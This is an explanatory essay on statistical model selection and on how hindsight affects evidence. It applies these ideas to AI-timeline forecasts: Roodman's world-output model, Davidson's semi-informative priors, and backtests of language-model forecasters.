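L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model, including its parameter values. L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to state the data using the model, which is −log₂ of the data's likelihood under the model.

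Writing down 20 particular tosses takes 20 bits with a code built for a fair coin. A code built for a coin with θ = 0.7 takes 17.6 bits, but the description must also specify 0.7. If sender and receiver have agreed on a list of five possible values (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), picking one takes 2.3 bits, for a total of 19.95, slightly less than the fair coin's 20. With a list of 101 values in steps of 0.01, specifying θ would take 6.7 bits and the total would be 24.3, so the unneeded precision would make the description longer than the fair coin's.

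The result depends on the list, which is one reason why Grünwald and Roos prefer a description in a single part. It uses the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) distribution, which gives each possible data set a probability proportional to the best fit the model could achieve on it:

P_NML(D) = L̂(D) / Σ L̂(D′)

The sum runs over every data set D′ that might have occurred, and its logarithm measures the model's complexity. The more data sets a model can fit well, the larger the sum. A model with no adjustable parameters has a sum of 1, so its complexity is zero.

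For the adjustable coin, the best-fit probability is, for example, 1 for 0 heads (with θ = 0) and 0.176 for 10 heads. The best-fit probabilities for all 21 possible counts add up to 6.29, so the complexity is 2.65 bits. The NML probability of 14 heads is 0.192/6.29, or 0.030. This is below the fair coin's 0.037, so the fair coin now scores better by 0.28 bits.

The winner changes because NML assigns more probability to extreme results. It gives 0 heads and 20 heads 16% each, compared with 5% each under the uniform prior, so less is left for 14 heads. Grünwald and Roos show that for large samples NML is practically indistinguishable from a marginal likelihood with Jeffreys' prior, which for a coin puts extra weight on probabilities of heads near 0 and 1. Jeffreys' prior gives a Bayes factor of 0.91 here, which also slightly favours the fair coin.

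Of all probability distributions, NML has the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best fit in hindsight, and this holds whether or not anyone believes the model. But for many common models, even a bell curve with an unknown mean, the sum is infinite. One then has to restrict the parameters or weight them with what Grünwald and Roos call a luckiness function. The analyst has to choose this function, as with a prior, but a large weight can express the hope that a parameter value will predict well without the belief that it is true.

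Rissanen's later paper *Stochastic Complexity and Modeling* presents the shortest code length achievable with a given class of models as a modification of algorithmic complexity. The class of models replaces the universal computer, so the code length can be computed, but it depends on the class.

### Scoring whole formulas

*Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* (2022) points out that criteria such as BIC count a formula's parameters but ignore the complexity of its form. This matters for fitted curves because θx and θ sin(exp(x²)), which each have one parameter, count as equally complex.

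Symbolic regression is a search for a formula that fits the data, in which the form of the formula varies as well as its parameters. The exhaustive version tries every formula that one can build from a chosen set of operators, up to a maximum size. Desmond (2025), in *(Exhaustive) Symbolic Regression and model selection by minimum description length*, ranks the results by

L(D) = −ln L̂ + k ln n + Σ ln cⱼ + Σ (½ ln Iᵢᵢ + ln |θ̂ᵢ|) − (p/2) ln 3

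Here k is the number of symbols in the formula and n is now the number of different symbols among them. The cⱼ are whole-number constants, the θ̂ᵢ are the p fitted parameters, and Iᵢᵢ measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around each one. Sharply determined parameters add more to the score because they need more digits. The unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits.

A straight line θ₀ + θ₁t has five symbols of four kinds (+, ×, θ and t), so its form takes 5 × log₂ 4, or 10 bits, to encode. An exponential θ₀ × θ₁ᵗ and a power law θ₀ × tᶿ¹ also have five symbols of four kinds, so they take 10 bits too. The three curves extrapolate very differently, but the choice between them depends entirely on the fit and the parameter terms.

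Desmond shows that this score is approximately a Bayesian posterior in which each formula has the prior probability e to the power −(k ln n + Σ ln cⱼ). The score therefore depends on the list of operators, which is a small version of the problem of choosing a computer. If tan is on the list, tan(x) takes 2 bits. Otherwise it has to be written as sin(x)/cos(x), which takes 10. The score can also depend on where a scale starts. A fitted date of 2030 takes 7.7 bits more when counted from year 0 than when counted as year 10 from 2020, because the score adds more bits for larger numbers.

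In Desmond's tests on astronomical data, short formulas scored better than established theory. On 32 measurements of how fast the universe was expanding at different times, the best formula beat the Friedmann equation, the standard one in cosmology, by 7.1 nats, or odds of 1,240 to 1. On data from 1,590 supernovae, a different formula won by odds of 136 to 1. The curves are nearly the same over the range of the data, so the new formulas score better because they are shorter, and Desmond does not conclude that the Friedmann equation is wrong.

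Another test used galaxy data simulated from a known formula. The scores gave nearly all the probability to formulas that level off at very low accelerations, although the known formula does not. Those formulas fit the data but behave wrongly outside its range, so they would fail in forecasting.

The oddest top-ranked formula, exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))), came from a problem in early-universe physics with only three measured numbers to fit. Desmond considers it unlikely to follow from any sensible physical theory. Replacing the prior with one learned from formulas physicists had already proposed gave more reasonable answers.

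### Akaike's criterion and its small-sample form

The Akaike information criterion (AIC) aims at accurate prediction and makes no use of the probability that a model is true. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, derive it from Kullback–Leibler information, which measures what is lost when a model g stands in for the true distribution f:

I(f, g) = ∫ f(x) ln [f(x) / g(x)] dx

This equals a constant minus the average of ln g(x) over new data from f. The constant is the same for every model, so comparing models only requires estimating each model's average logarithmic score on new data.

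The score on the old data is too flattering, because the same observations first set the parameters and then graded them. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed that for large samples and reasonably good models the excess is about one nat for each of the K fitted parameters. Subtracting K and multiplying by −2, for historical reasons, gives

AIC = −2 ln L̂ + 2K

The adjustable coin has one parameter, so its AIC penalty is one nat, or 1.44 bits, and it still leads by 0.93 bits. Schwarz noted that BIC has a larger penalty per parameter than AIC when there are eight or more observations, because ½ ln n is then greater than 1.

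In small samples AIC charges too little. The corrected version is

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1) / (n − K − 1)

Burnham and Anderson advise using AICc when there are fewer than about 40 observations per parameter. The coin has 20, and the correction reduces its lead to 0.77 bits. For a straight line through eight points, K is 3, because the size of the scatter counts as a parameter along with the slope and intercept. The correction then doubles the penalty from 6 to 12.

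The ordinary criteria fail on the wiggly curve from the first section, which has ten coefficients for ten points, when the size of the scatter is also fitted. For bell-shaped errors, AIC then becomes n ln σ̂² + 2K, where σ̂² is the average squared miss. The curve passes through every point, so σ̂² is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and the curve gets the best possible score. BIC fails in the same way. In AICc, the denominator n − K − 1 is −2, where the formula is not valid. Fixing the size of the scatter beforehand, as the first section did, avoids the problem.

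### Leave-one-out predictive scores

One can also estimate performance on new data directly, by hiding each observation in turn and predicting it from the others. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015), in *Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC*, define the score as

ELPD-LOO = Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ)

where y₋ᵢ is all the data except yᵢ. ELPD stands for expected log pointwise predictive density and LOO for leave-one-out.

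If we hide one of the coin's heads, 13 heads and 6 tails remain. With a uniform prior, the adjustable coin then gives heads a probability of (13 + 1)/(19 + 2), or 2/3. If we hide a tail, it gives tails a probability of 6/21, or 2/7. The 20 scores add up to −19.03 bits, compared with −20 for the fair coin, which predicts 1/2 every time. This lead of 0.97 bits is close to the 0.93 bits under AIC because, as Yao and colleagues mention, leave-one-out scoring of best-fit models becomes equal to AIC in large samples.

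The lead is also very uncertain. The adjustable coin gains 0.42 bits on each head and loses 0.81 on each tail, so over only 20 tosses the standard error of the total is about 2.6 bits, more than twice the 0.97-bit lead.

Leave-one-out scores depend much less on the prior than marginal likelihoods do. Replacing the uniform prior with Jeffreys' prior lowers the coin's leave-one-out score by 0.08 bits but its log marginal likelihood by 0.50 bits. After 19 tosses, the prior has little influence on the prediction of the twentieth.

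Fitting a complicated model once for every data point can take a long time, so Vehtari and colleagues estimate all the leave-one-out predictions from a single fit by reweighting its simulated parameter values. Their method also computes a figure, k̂, that indicates how reliable the estimate is for each observation. If k̂ is above about 0.7, the modeller should refit the model without that observation or check it by leaving out larger groups. High values usually come from highly influential observations, which in a short trend can easily include the first and last points.

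Data with a trend also fit poorly with the assumptions of cross-validation. *Understanding predictive information criteria for Bayesian models* (2013) notes that the method requires dividing the data into separate pieces, ideally ones that are independent given the model. If we hide a measurement from 2022 and keep those from 2021 and 2023, we test how well the model fills a gap. To test how well it forecasts, we need to predict each observation from earlier ones only and score those predictions.

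### Why the scores can disagree

Here are all the results for the adjustable coin.

| Score | Cost of the adjustable θ (bits) | Lead over the fair coin (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit alone | 0 | 2.37 |
| ELPD-LOO, uniform prior | 1.41 | 0.97 |
| AIC | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| AICc | 1.60 | 0.77 |
| Marginal likelihood, uniform prior | 2.01 | 0.37 |
| BIC | 2.16 | 0.21 |
| NML | 2.65 | −0.28 |

These differences matter little here, because 14 heads in 20 tosses is weak evidence. With more data the disagreement can become serious. Suppose a coin lands heads 5,100 times in 10,000 tosses. The best-fitting θ is 0.51, and its log-likelihood is 2 nats higher than the fair coin's. AIC subtracts 1 nat from that lead and favors the adjustable coin by odds of 2.7 to 1. BIC subtracts 4.6 nats and favors the fair coin by 13 to 1. The exact Bayes factor, with a uniform prior, favors the fair coin by 11 to 1.

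The arithmetic is correct. BIC approximates the posterior odds between "exactly fair" and "anything from 0 to 1", and the second model's odds are lower because most of its prior probability was on values of θ far from 0.51. AIC estimates whether a coin with θ fitted to these tosses will predict the next 10,000 better than a fair coin will. That prediction uses only the fitted value, 0.51, so it doesn't matter how many other values the model allowed before fitting.

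The choice between them depends on whether one thinks a candidate model could be exactly true. If an exactly fair coin is a serious possibility, the posterior odds are informative, and a Bayesian would use them for prediction too. If no real coin has a θ of exactly 0.5, the probability that this one does is of little interest. Burnham and Anderson likewise regard all models as approximations, and expect the best one to get larger as the sample grows, because more data can reveal smaller effects.

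AIC can also serve as a posterior probability, but only with an unusual prior. In the coin example, AIC's odds are posterior odds only if the prior odds favoured the adjustable coin by about √n/e, which is 1.6 to 1 for 20 tosses and 37 to 1 for 10,000. Burnham and Anderson call a prior like this, which depends on the sample size and the number of parameters, "savvy". *Model weights and the foundations of multimodel inference* (2006) objects that such priors strongly favour complex models, and in some cases put nearly all their weight on the most complex ones. This is a good objection to reporting AIC weights as probabilities of truth, but a weaker one to using AIC only to choose a model for prediction.

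### Choosing, averaging or stacking

After scoring the models, a forecaster can use the best one alone. In the 20-toss example, that is the adjustable coin, which gives the next toss a 15/22, or 68%, probability of heads. But this ignores the fair coin, which is almost as probable, and Yao and colleagues warn that selecting one model can be unstable and waste information.

Bayesian model averaging, which gave the combined forecast of models A and B in the first section, keeps both models. With equal priors, their weights are 56% and 44%, and the forecast for heads falls to 60%.

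Stacking chooses the weights by predictive success. In the version that Yao and colleagues recommend, the weights wₖ are the ones that maximise

Σᵢ log Σₖ wₖ P(yᵢ | y₋ᵢ, Mₖ)

subject to being non-negative and adding up to 1. This treats the combined forecast as a single forecaster and gives it the best leave-one-out score it can get. For the coin it puts 73% on the adjustable model, and the forecast for heads is 63%.

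Averaging is the right method if one of the candidate models is true and the priors are sound. If every candidate is false, the posterior probabilities still add up to 1, and as data accumulate, nearly all the weight goes to the model closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler information, even though that model may be far from the truth.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the only candidates are a model that always says 30% and one that always says 80%. After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the 80% model is ahead by about 6,000 to 1, so the averaged forecast is about 80%, and more tosses will tend to move it even closer to 80%. Stacking gives the 80% model a weight of 0.6 and the other 0.4, so the combined forecast is exactly 60%. The stacking weights describe a useful mixture of two false models, not the probability that either is true.

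The theory behind stacking is weaker for the problems where people would most like to use it. In *M-complete* problems, the true model is not among the candidates, but one could in principle specify it. *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* (2016) shows that stacking approaches the best Bayesian decision for these problems as the data grow. In *M-open* problems, which surely include forecasting AI progress, nobody can specify the true model. The proof does not carry over to them, although stacking has worked well there in practice.

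Yao and colleagues would ideally avoid the choice by building one larger model that contains the candidates as special cases. For the coin, this model could use a prior on θ with a peak near 0.5 and broad tails. Such a model is harder to build when the candidates are a fitted curve and a simulation of research spending. Stacking them is easier, but it needs enough past predictions to tell the candidates apart. Weights chosen for predicting one hidden measurement at a time may also be wrong for a forecast ten years ahead.

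## When fit to known outcomes counts as evidence

Bayes' rule uses the same likelihood P(D | M) whether the model M was written in 1950 or last week, after its author had studied the data D closely. Yet most people would trust a timeline model from 2015 that went on to match the next ten years more than one built in 2025 to match those years. Philosophers call a theory's fit to an outcome prediction if its author did not use the outcome in building it, and accommodation if the author built the theory to fit.

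### The problem of old evidence

In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour argued that Bayesians cannot learn anything from outcomes they already know. On the usual Bayesian definition, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if P(H | E) is greater than P(H). Suppose that H implies E, so that P(E | H) = 1. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / P(E) = P(H) / P(E)

Einstein's general theory of relativity gained support from explaining a quirk in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. A simple application of Bayes' theorem wrongly implies that evidence E can't support a hypothesis H if E is already known. For someone who knows that E happened, P(E) = 1, so P(H | E) = P(H) and E gives H no support.

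The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes Colin Howson's reply, which is to use the probabilities one would have had without knowing E. P(E) is then less than 1, so E can support H as usual. Daniel Garber suggested instead that even if E is old, the logical discovery that H implies E is new and can raise the probability of H. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that no solution of Garber's type can work and that a straightforward Bayesian one was already available. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, attributes the whole problem to an elementary error by Glymour.

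It seems that known outcomes can count as evidence for or against a formal forecasting model, because the model's rule determines their likelihood whether or not we already know they happened. For example, a fair-coin model gives heads a probability of 1/2 even after we have watched the coin land.

A remaining problem is that a forecaster's reported prior may already reflect the data, because everyone who judges timeline models knows something about the history of computing. Suppose M gave some known results a probability of 1/4 and its rival gave them 1/32, and that someone who had never seen the results would think the two models equally probable. The posterior odds should then be 8 to 1 in favor of M. But a forecaster who already finds M eight times as plausible because of those results, and then multiplies by the likelihood ratio, will get 64 to 1, counting the same 3 bits of evidence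 twice.

### Does accommodation deserve less credit?

Ronald Giere argued in 1984 that facts give no support to a hypothesis built to fit them. He reasoned that such a hypothesis was bound to fit those facts, so testing it against them could not have refuted it.

Deborah Mayo objects, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that "bound to fit" has two meanings. A hypothesis built from the data would have fitted whatever the data had been, but the argument needs it to be bound to fit whether or not it is true. Suppose a teacher adds up a class's test scores, divides by the number of students, and concludes that the class average is 61. The teacher built this hypothesis from the scores, and the scores establish it beyond doubt. Howson makes the same point with an urn of tickets. If 300 of 1,000 random draws are black, the draws are good evidence that about 30% of the tickets are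 black, even though the 30% figure came from the draws.

Both examples rest on an assumption. The urn inference assumes random draws from a fixed mixture, with only the proportion in doubt. John Worrall argues that data needed to set a free parameter support the resulting specific theory only if the general theory has independent support, and that they typically give the general theory no support themselves. For example, one can calculate the wavelength of sodium light from the bands it makes after passing through two slits, but the calculation assumes that light is a wave. Similarly, for a trend in AI capabilities, any two measurements will give an exponential curve a doubling time, so they are no evidence that the growth is exponential. A third measurement can test the curve because it may not fall on it.

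On Worrall's view, whether data count as evidence for a theory depends on whether building the theory required them, not on when the theory was proposed. *Prediction and accommodation revisited* defends this view against Patrick Maher, who had argued that time order can matter. In Maher's thought experiment, one person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person announces all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both have stated the same theory, yet we would believe only the second person about toss 100. Even if only one person in a billion can reliably predict coin tosses, a prior of about 2⁻³⁰, the chance of guessing 99 tosses correctly is 2⁻⁹⁹, so reliability is the better explanation by about 69 bits.

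In Marc Lange's variation on Maher's coin-toss example, the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and we believe both people about equally, even though only one announced the tosses in advance. Solomonoff's prior leads to the same conclusion, because an alternating sequence has a short program whether or not anyone announced it in advance, while 99 irregular tosses almost certainly have none. In Maher's original example, the successful announcements are extra data about the person who made them. A forecaster's record can therefore add to the evidence for a model, but it is separate from the model's fit to known outcomes.

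Peter Lipton gives a more practical reason to discount fit to known outcomes. A theorist who has to accommodate an awkward fact may adjust the theory in an unnatural way, and scientists are imperfect judges of how natural their own adjustments are. So when we learn that someone accommodated a fact, we have reason to suspect fudging that neither we nor the author can see. A successful prediction doesn't raise this suspicion, because an author can't fudge a theory to fit an unknown result.

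Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober made the suspicion precise in 2004 by identifying the fudging with overfitting. They imagine two scientists with the same data. Penny built her theory on the first part of the data and correctly predicted the rest, while Annie built hers after seeing all of it. Hitchcock and Sober hold that if we can see both theories and calculate their scores on Akaike's criterion, knowing which scientist made predictions adds no evidence, because the criterion already penalizes adjustable parameters. If we can't see the theories or don't know how the scientists arrived at them, Penny's success is evidence that she didn't overfit, and we have no such evidence about Annie.

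This seems to be the best account for timeline models. The discount for hindsight is a substitute for a penalty that we would rather calculate directly. The size of the discount should depend on how much the author has disclosed.

### What a prior fixed in advance would do

Modellers can choose the parameters, the form of the model and the data to fit outcomes they already know. The marginal likelihood accounts for the choice of parameters, provided that their prior doesn't also come from the data. Dividing the prior among all the forms the modeller could have chosen can account for the choice of form in the same way.

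Suppose a modeller tries 256 combinations of formula and break date, all equally plausible beforehand, and publishes the best. It gives the data a probability of 2⁻²⁰, and the other 255 fit so badly that we can ignore them. A colleague considered only one model, which gives the same data a probability of 2⁻²⁴. If the colleague's model and the whole family of 256 each start with a prior of 1/2, the published model has a prior of 2⁻⁹. Adding the base-2 logs of prior and fit, the published model scores −9 − 20 = −29 bits and the colleague's scores −1 − 24 = −25 bits. The published model therefore scores 4 bits lower overall, even though it fits the data 4 bits better.

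Once we have applied the 8-bit penalty for choosing one model out of 256, we don't need a further penalty for hindsight. The score is the same whether the modeller looked at the data before or after proposing the model. John Maynard Keynes reached a similar conclusion in 1921. He thought that the special value of prediction was imaginary, and that theories proposed before the data only seem better because their authors usually had some other reason to propose them. In Bayesian terms, those theories had higher priors.

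In practice, readers see only one of the 256 models. Counting the models the author tried is not enough to correct for this, because someone who fitted a single curve after looking at a graph might have chosen a different curve if the graph had looked different. A prior fixed beforehand would have had to include both curves.

A prior over models doesn't account for the choice of data either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study that compared many aspects of infants' upbringing with many later traits and found several high correlations. With 100 comparisons and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant correlations. A modeller who can choose among several measures of AI progress and several starting years can likewise find a good fit by chance. The remedy is to score every model on all the relevant series, or at least to show how the result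 changes with the choice of data.

### Held-out periods and sequential scores

Few modellers can list every model they might have built, so a simpler safeguard is to keep some data out of the fitting. For instance, one could fit a trend to AI systems released up to 2022 and score its predictions for 2023 to 2025. A curve that fits only because it matches quirks of the earlier years will do badly on this out-of-sample test.

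When data are scarce, holding out a period leaves fewer observations for fitting the model, and the test may use only three or four points. A held-out period also loses its value with repeated use. If a modeller tries twenty versions and keeps the one that does best on 2023 to 2025, those years have become part of the fitting.

The statistician Philip Dawid's prequential method (from "predictive" and "sequential") tests a forecasting system on every observation. It scores a series of one-step forecasts, each made only from the earlier data. For example, if a coin with an unknown chance of heads and a uniform prior lands heads, heads, tails, heads, the forecast probabilities of those results are 1/2, 2/3, 1/4 and 3/5. Their product is 1/20, which equals the marginal likelihood of the sequence. The score therefore already penalizes flexibility, because an adjustable model has to make its early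 forecasts with little data to fit.

The method also exposes careless fitting. A forecaster who always uses the best-fitting value would be certain of heads after the first two tosses and would receive an infinite penalty on the third. The method needs only forecasts and outcomes, so it can be applied to a simulation or a human expert as easily as to a statistical model. For a trend, it also tests forecasting better than leave-one-out scores do.

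Neither safeguard removes hindsight completely. Someone who builds a model in 2026 and refits its parameters at each past date has still chosen its form knowing the whole record. Only a model published before the outcomes, together with a rule for updating it, avoids this problem.

### Roodman's model of world output

David Roodman's model of the world economy illustrates all of these points. Roodman was working for Open Philanthropy, a funder interested in the long-run effects of AI, and wanted to know whether economic history made another great acceleration in growth likely.

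In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues had already forecast that population growth would accelerate towards a breaking point. They fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population. The curve matched the past well and reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They were presumably joking about the date, but their forecast of ever faster growth was wrong within a decade. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) reports that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved.

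Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, models gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy. If Y is GWP, the equation is

dY = (sY¹⁺ᴮ + δY) dt + σ√(Y · Y¹⁺ᴮ) dW

The term with s is growth from reinvested output, δ is a constant rate of decay or growth, and dW is a random shock at each instant, whose size depends on σ. The crucial parameter is B. Without decay or shocks, the growth rate is sYᴮ. If B is zero, this is constant and growth is exponential. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and output follows

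Y = (sB(t_c − t))⁻¹ᐟᴮ

which becomes infinite at the date t_c. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each halving of the time left until t_c multiplies output by about 3.5.

The random term makes it possible to score the model. In a comment on a later critique of this literature, Roodman points out that people often write a model as a curve plus an error and stop there. Every curve then fits, including the Manhattan skyline, because the error absorbs whatever the curve misses. A modeler has to specify how the errors behave before calling the data more probable under one model than another. In Roodman's equation, shocks also have lasting effects. For example, a plague that shrinks the economy slows its later growth.

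The data begin in 10,000 BCE with gross world product of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400) and end in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. Roodman gives the oldest observations a third of the weight of modern ones. Starting from 2019, the fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a standard error of eight years, and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that output never becomes infinite. Roodman reads the infinity as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could grow enormously, most plausibly through AI, or collapse, rather than as a literal prediction.

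When Roodman simulates thousands of histories from 10,000 BCE, actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles. This close fit is weak evidence for his model. He estimated the parameters from the same series, so the simulated histories had to centre roughly on the real one.

Roodman therefore also ran a sequential test. For each observation from 1600 onwards, he refitted the model to only the earlier data, simulated paths forward, and noted the percentile of those paths at which the actual value fell. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the paths that started in 1700. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th, and all four values since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the 14 percentiles would be spread evenly with no pattern, and only about 1% of such series would have three in a row above the 90th. Roodman concludes that the model can't fully account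 for the industrial revolution or the slow, steady growth of recent decades.

A model with poor percentiles may still do better than other models. Roodman tested a purely exponential alternative on the longest version of the data, which begins in 1 million BCE, and firmly rejected it. So the record favours acceleration over a constant growth rate, but it gives much less reason to trust the predicted date of the explosion. Roodman's method gives a median of 2031 on the series as it stood in 2000. Nineteen more years of data moved the median 16 years later, to 2047.

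The date also depends on the data used. The series from 1 million BCE gives 2060 with annual figures after 1950 and 2041 with one figure per decade. Roodman prefers the version that gives 2047 because he thinks that language changed the nature of human development and that annual data mix short-term fluctuations into the long-term trend. He also published the alternatives, so readers can see how much his choice affects the date.

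### Hanson's eras and Garfinkel's doubts

In 2000 the economist Robin Hanson offered a rival description of the same history, modelling world output as a sum of exponential terms, each with its own constant growth rate. The fastest-growing term starts out tiny and eventually dominates, so the economy passes through eras of hunting, farming and industry, and the growth rate changes abruptly between them. From the spacing and size of past changes, Hanson projected a further era in which output would double within days.

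His model handles the industrial revolution more easily than Roodman's, but it has more parameters. Each of its three exponentials has a starting level and a growth rate, which makes six parameters, or seven with the size of the scatter. Roodman's equation has four in total. The main series has 36 observations, so the Bayesian information criterion penalizes each extra parameter by about 2.6 bits, or about 8 bits for three. One participant in the online debate argued similarly that any particular set of three exponentials deserves a lower prior than any particular version of a simpler model. Another replied that knowledge of similar systems, many of which grow in bursts, could easily outweigh the difference in complexity.

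Calculating a likelihood for both models on the same data would settle this, but Roodman complains that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in this literature, never specified how to measure the quality of fit. The answer might not change the forecast much. Roodman notes that if each era is far faster than the last, a sequence of eras also leads towards something like a singularity.

Ben Garfinkel questioned the historical growth data in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, which he wrote after a long private study of premodern growth. He examined the hypothesis that the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the economy for most of history. Roodman objects that this amounts to B = 1, while any B above zero leads to a singularity. But Garfinkel's doubts about the evidence apply to both versions. One participant took his basic point to be that the data aren't good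 enough to show whether growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution. Among the alternatives to smooth acceleration, Garfinkel finds it most likely that growth in earlier eras was messy and hard to characterise, but stayed below some rough ceiling.

Roodman's account of his sources partly supports these doubts. The historians whose ancient population figures he uses wrote that they hadn't "pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Later authors largely copied or adjusted earlier estimates, so their agreement is weak confirmation. For income per person before 1500, Roodman had to fill the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians believe that it rose in Europe after the Black Death. Sources can even disagree on the direction of change. Between the years 1 and 1000, average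 income falls from $467 to $453 in Angus Maddison's estimates but rises from $404 to $494 under a method used by Brad De Long.

Roodman checked whether such errors matter by raising or lowering all the figures in proportion to their uncertainty. The median date only moved between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that errors in a single direction matter little, but it doesn't test for errors in the shape of the series. If scholars filled gaps with smooth curves, a smooth model will fit partly because it resembles their assumptions. The likelihood then measures agreement with a reconstruction, so each bit is weaker evidence for the model than it appears.

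Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, written after Garfinkel's critique, still describes the past as a reasonable though ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. That is a fair summary of the evidence that B is above zero, but supporting a median of 2047 takes much more evidence.

### Which past outcomes separate timeline models

An outcome is evidence for one model over another only to the extent that they gave it different probabilities. For example, nobody built artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the 70 years from 1956, when the Dartmouth conference founded the field, through 2025. A model with a 1% chance of success each year gives 70 failures in a row a probability of 0.99⁷⁰, or 0.49. A model with a 4% chance gives them a probability of 0.057. The failures therefore favour the 1% model by 3.1 bits.

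The years without AGI since 1956 hardly affect a model in which AGI was impossible until 2025 and has had a 4% chance per year since then. That model gives the record a probability of 0.96. It fits the record about 4 bits better than a model with a 4% chance per year from 1956, but the two make identical forecasts for the future, so choosing between them doesn't change the forecast. A model with a 1% chance per year from 1956 fits only about 1 bit worse than the late-starting model, but gives AGI a 10% chance from 2026 to 2036, compared with 36% for the late-starting model.

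The late start is an example of a choice made in hindsight. If someone had thought in advance that the 4% chance was equally likely to begin in any year from 1956 to 2025, their model would have a marginal likelihood of 0.32, and a 2025 start would have a posterior probability of only 4%. To justify a likelihood of 0.96, a forecaster needs a reason for the date other than the absence of AGI, such as an estimate of when computers would become powerful enough.

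Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors took the record of failure to develop AGI as its main evidence. As Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains, the method treats each year as a trial with the same unknown probability of success. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, under which the chance of a first success after n failures is 1/(n + 2). In 2021, this gave about a 1.5% chance of AGI in the following year. But for the Dartmouth participants, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years.

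Davidson replaced this starting point with one that takes in some common sense about new technologies. The chance of success after n failures becomes

P(success next | n failures) = v / (v/p₁ + n)

where p₁ is the chance of success on the first trial and v, the number of "virtual successes", controls how slowly the estimate falls. Suppose that p₁ is 1/100. After 100 failures the estimate is 1/200 if v is 1, but still 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson mostly uses 1. He bases p₁ on how long it took to develop other ambitious technologies and to prove well-known mathematical conjectures. A value of about 1 in 300 reproduces his central estimate for yearly trials, which is a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

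We can now score all these models on the same 70 years.

| Model | Probability of no AGI, 1956–2025 | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4% a year from 2025 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| Davidson's rule, first trial 1/300 | 0.81 | 0.3 |
| 1% a year from 1956 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
| 4% a year from 1956 | 0.057 | 4.1 |
| Laplace's rule from 1956 | 0.014 | 6.1 |

Laplace's rule scores nearly 6 bits worse than Davidson's. That gap deserves some discount because Davidson knew about the failures when he chose p₁, but only a modest one, because he took the value from other technologies. The top row shows that a model can get the best score even if its predictions had little chance of being wrong.

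Besides calendar years, Davidson also counted as trials each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers, and each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 8% when trials are defined by researchers' work and 15% when they are defined by computing power. Davidson gives the three definitions equal weight, and his overall central estimate is 8%. Knowing that AGI hasn't been developed yet does little to help us choose among the definitions, because that outcome is very likely under all three when p₁ is small.

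Epoch AI lists the method's failure to consider how close present systems are to AGI as a weakness. Most of the useful evidence for scoring must also come from how close systems are to AGI, because a single yes-or-no outcome that every sensible model expected can yield only a fraction of a bit. Models that also predict intermediate results, such as how capable systems were in 2020 or 2024, can gain or lose bits on each one.

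### Language models that already know the answers

Backtests have become a common way to evaluate language models as forecasters. A researcher takes questions from, say, 2023, asks a model to forecast them as if it were still that year, and scores the answers against what happened. Researchers can use thousands of resolved questions without waiting for outcomes, but the model's training data may contain the answers.

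A model that has seen a small share of the outcomes can score as well as a skilled forecaster. Suppose it has memorized the outcomes of 30% of a set of yes-or-no questions and assigns them 95% probability, but knows nothing about the rest and assigns 50% there. Its average logarithmic score is 0.72 bits per question, where lower is better. A forecaster who gives 80% to the likelier answer every time, and is right 80% of the time, gets the same score. On questions about the future, the model would score 1 bit, the same as answering 50% every time.

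Daniel Paleka and colleagues examined such problems in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) and urged caution about claims that these systems match human forecasters. A developer's stated training cutoff is not a complete safeguard, because subsequent training can add later information. Search tools can also leak later information, since a search engine restricted to pages from before a certain date may still return pages edited since then, and it ranks results using later knowledge.

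The way questions are selected can also reveal their answers. If a researcher in 2025 collects resolved questions from 2023 of the form "Will this happen before 2030?", nearly all the answers will be yes, because such questions usually can't resolve to no until 2030. A model that has learned to predict yes will score very well even if it has no information about the events.

The most secure remedy is to use only questions about events that haven't happened yet, as the benchmark ForecastBench does, but researchers then have to wait for the answers. They can also train a model only on text from before a chosen date. Such a model could even supply a prior formed without knowledge of the outcome, which Howson calls for in his reply to Glymour and no living forecaster has. But the people who train the model know what happened, and if they keep adjusting it until its backtests look good, their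 knowledge of the outcome will leak into it.

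## Trend curves fitted to AI task lengths

METR summarizes each AI system's successes and failures on a set of tasks as a single number, its time horizon. Many forecasters use these numbers as a record of AI progress and fit a curve to them over time. Several curves fit about equally well but give very different forecasts. Errors in the measured horizons can also look like evidence for one curve over another.

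### How METR measures a time horizon

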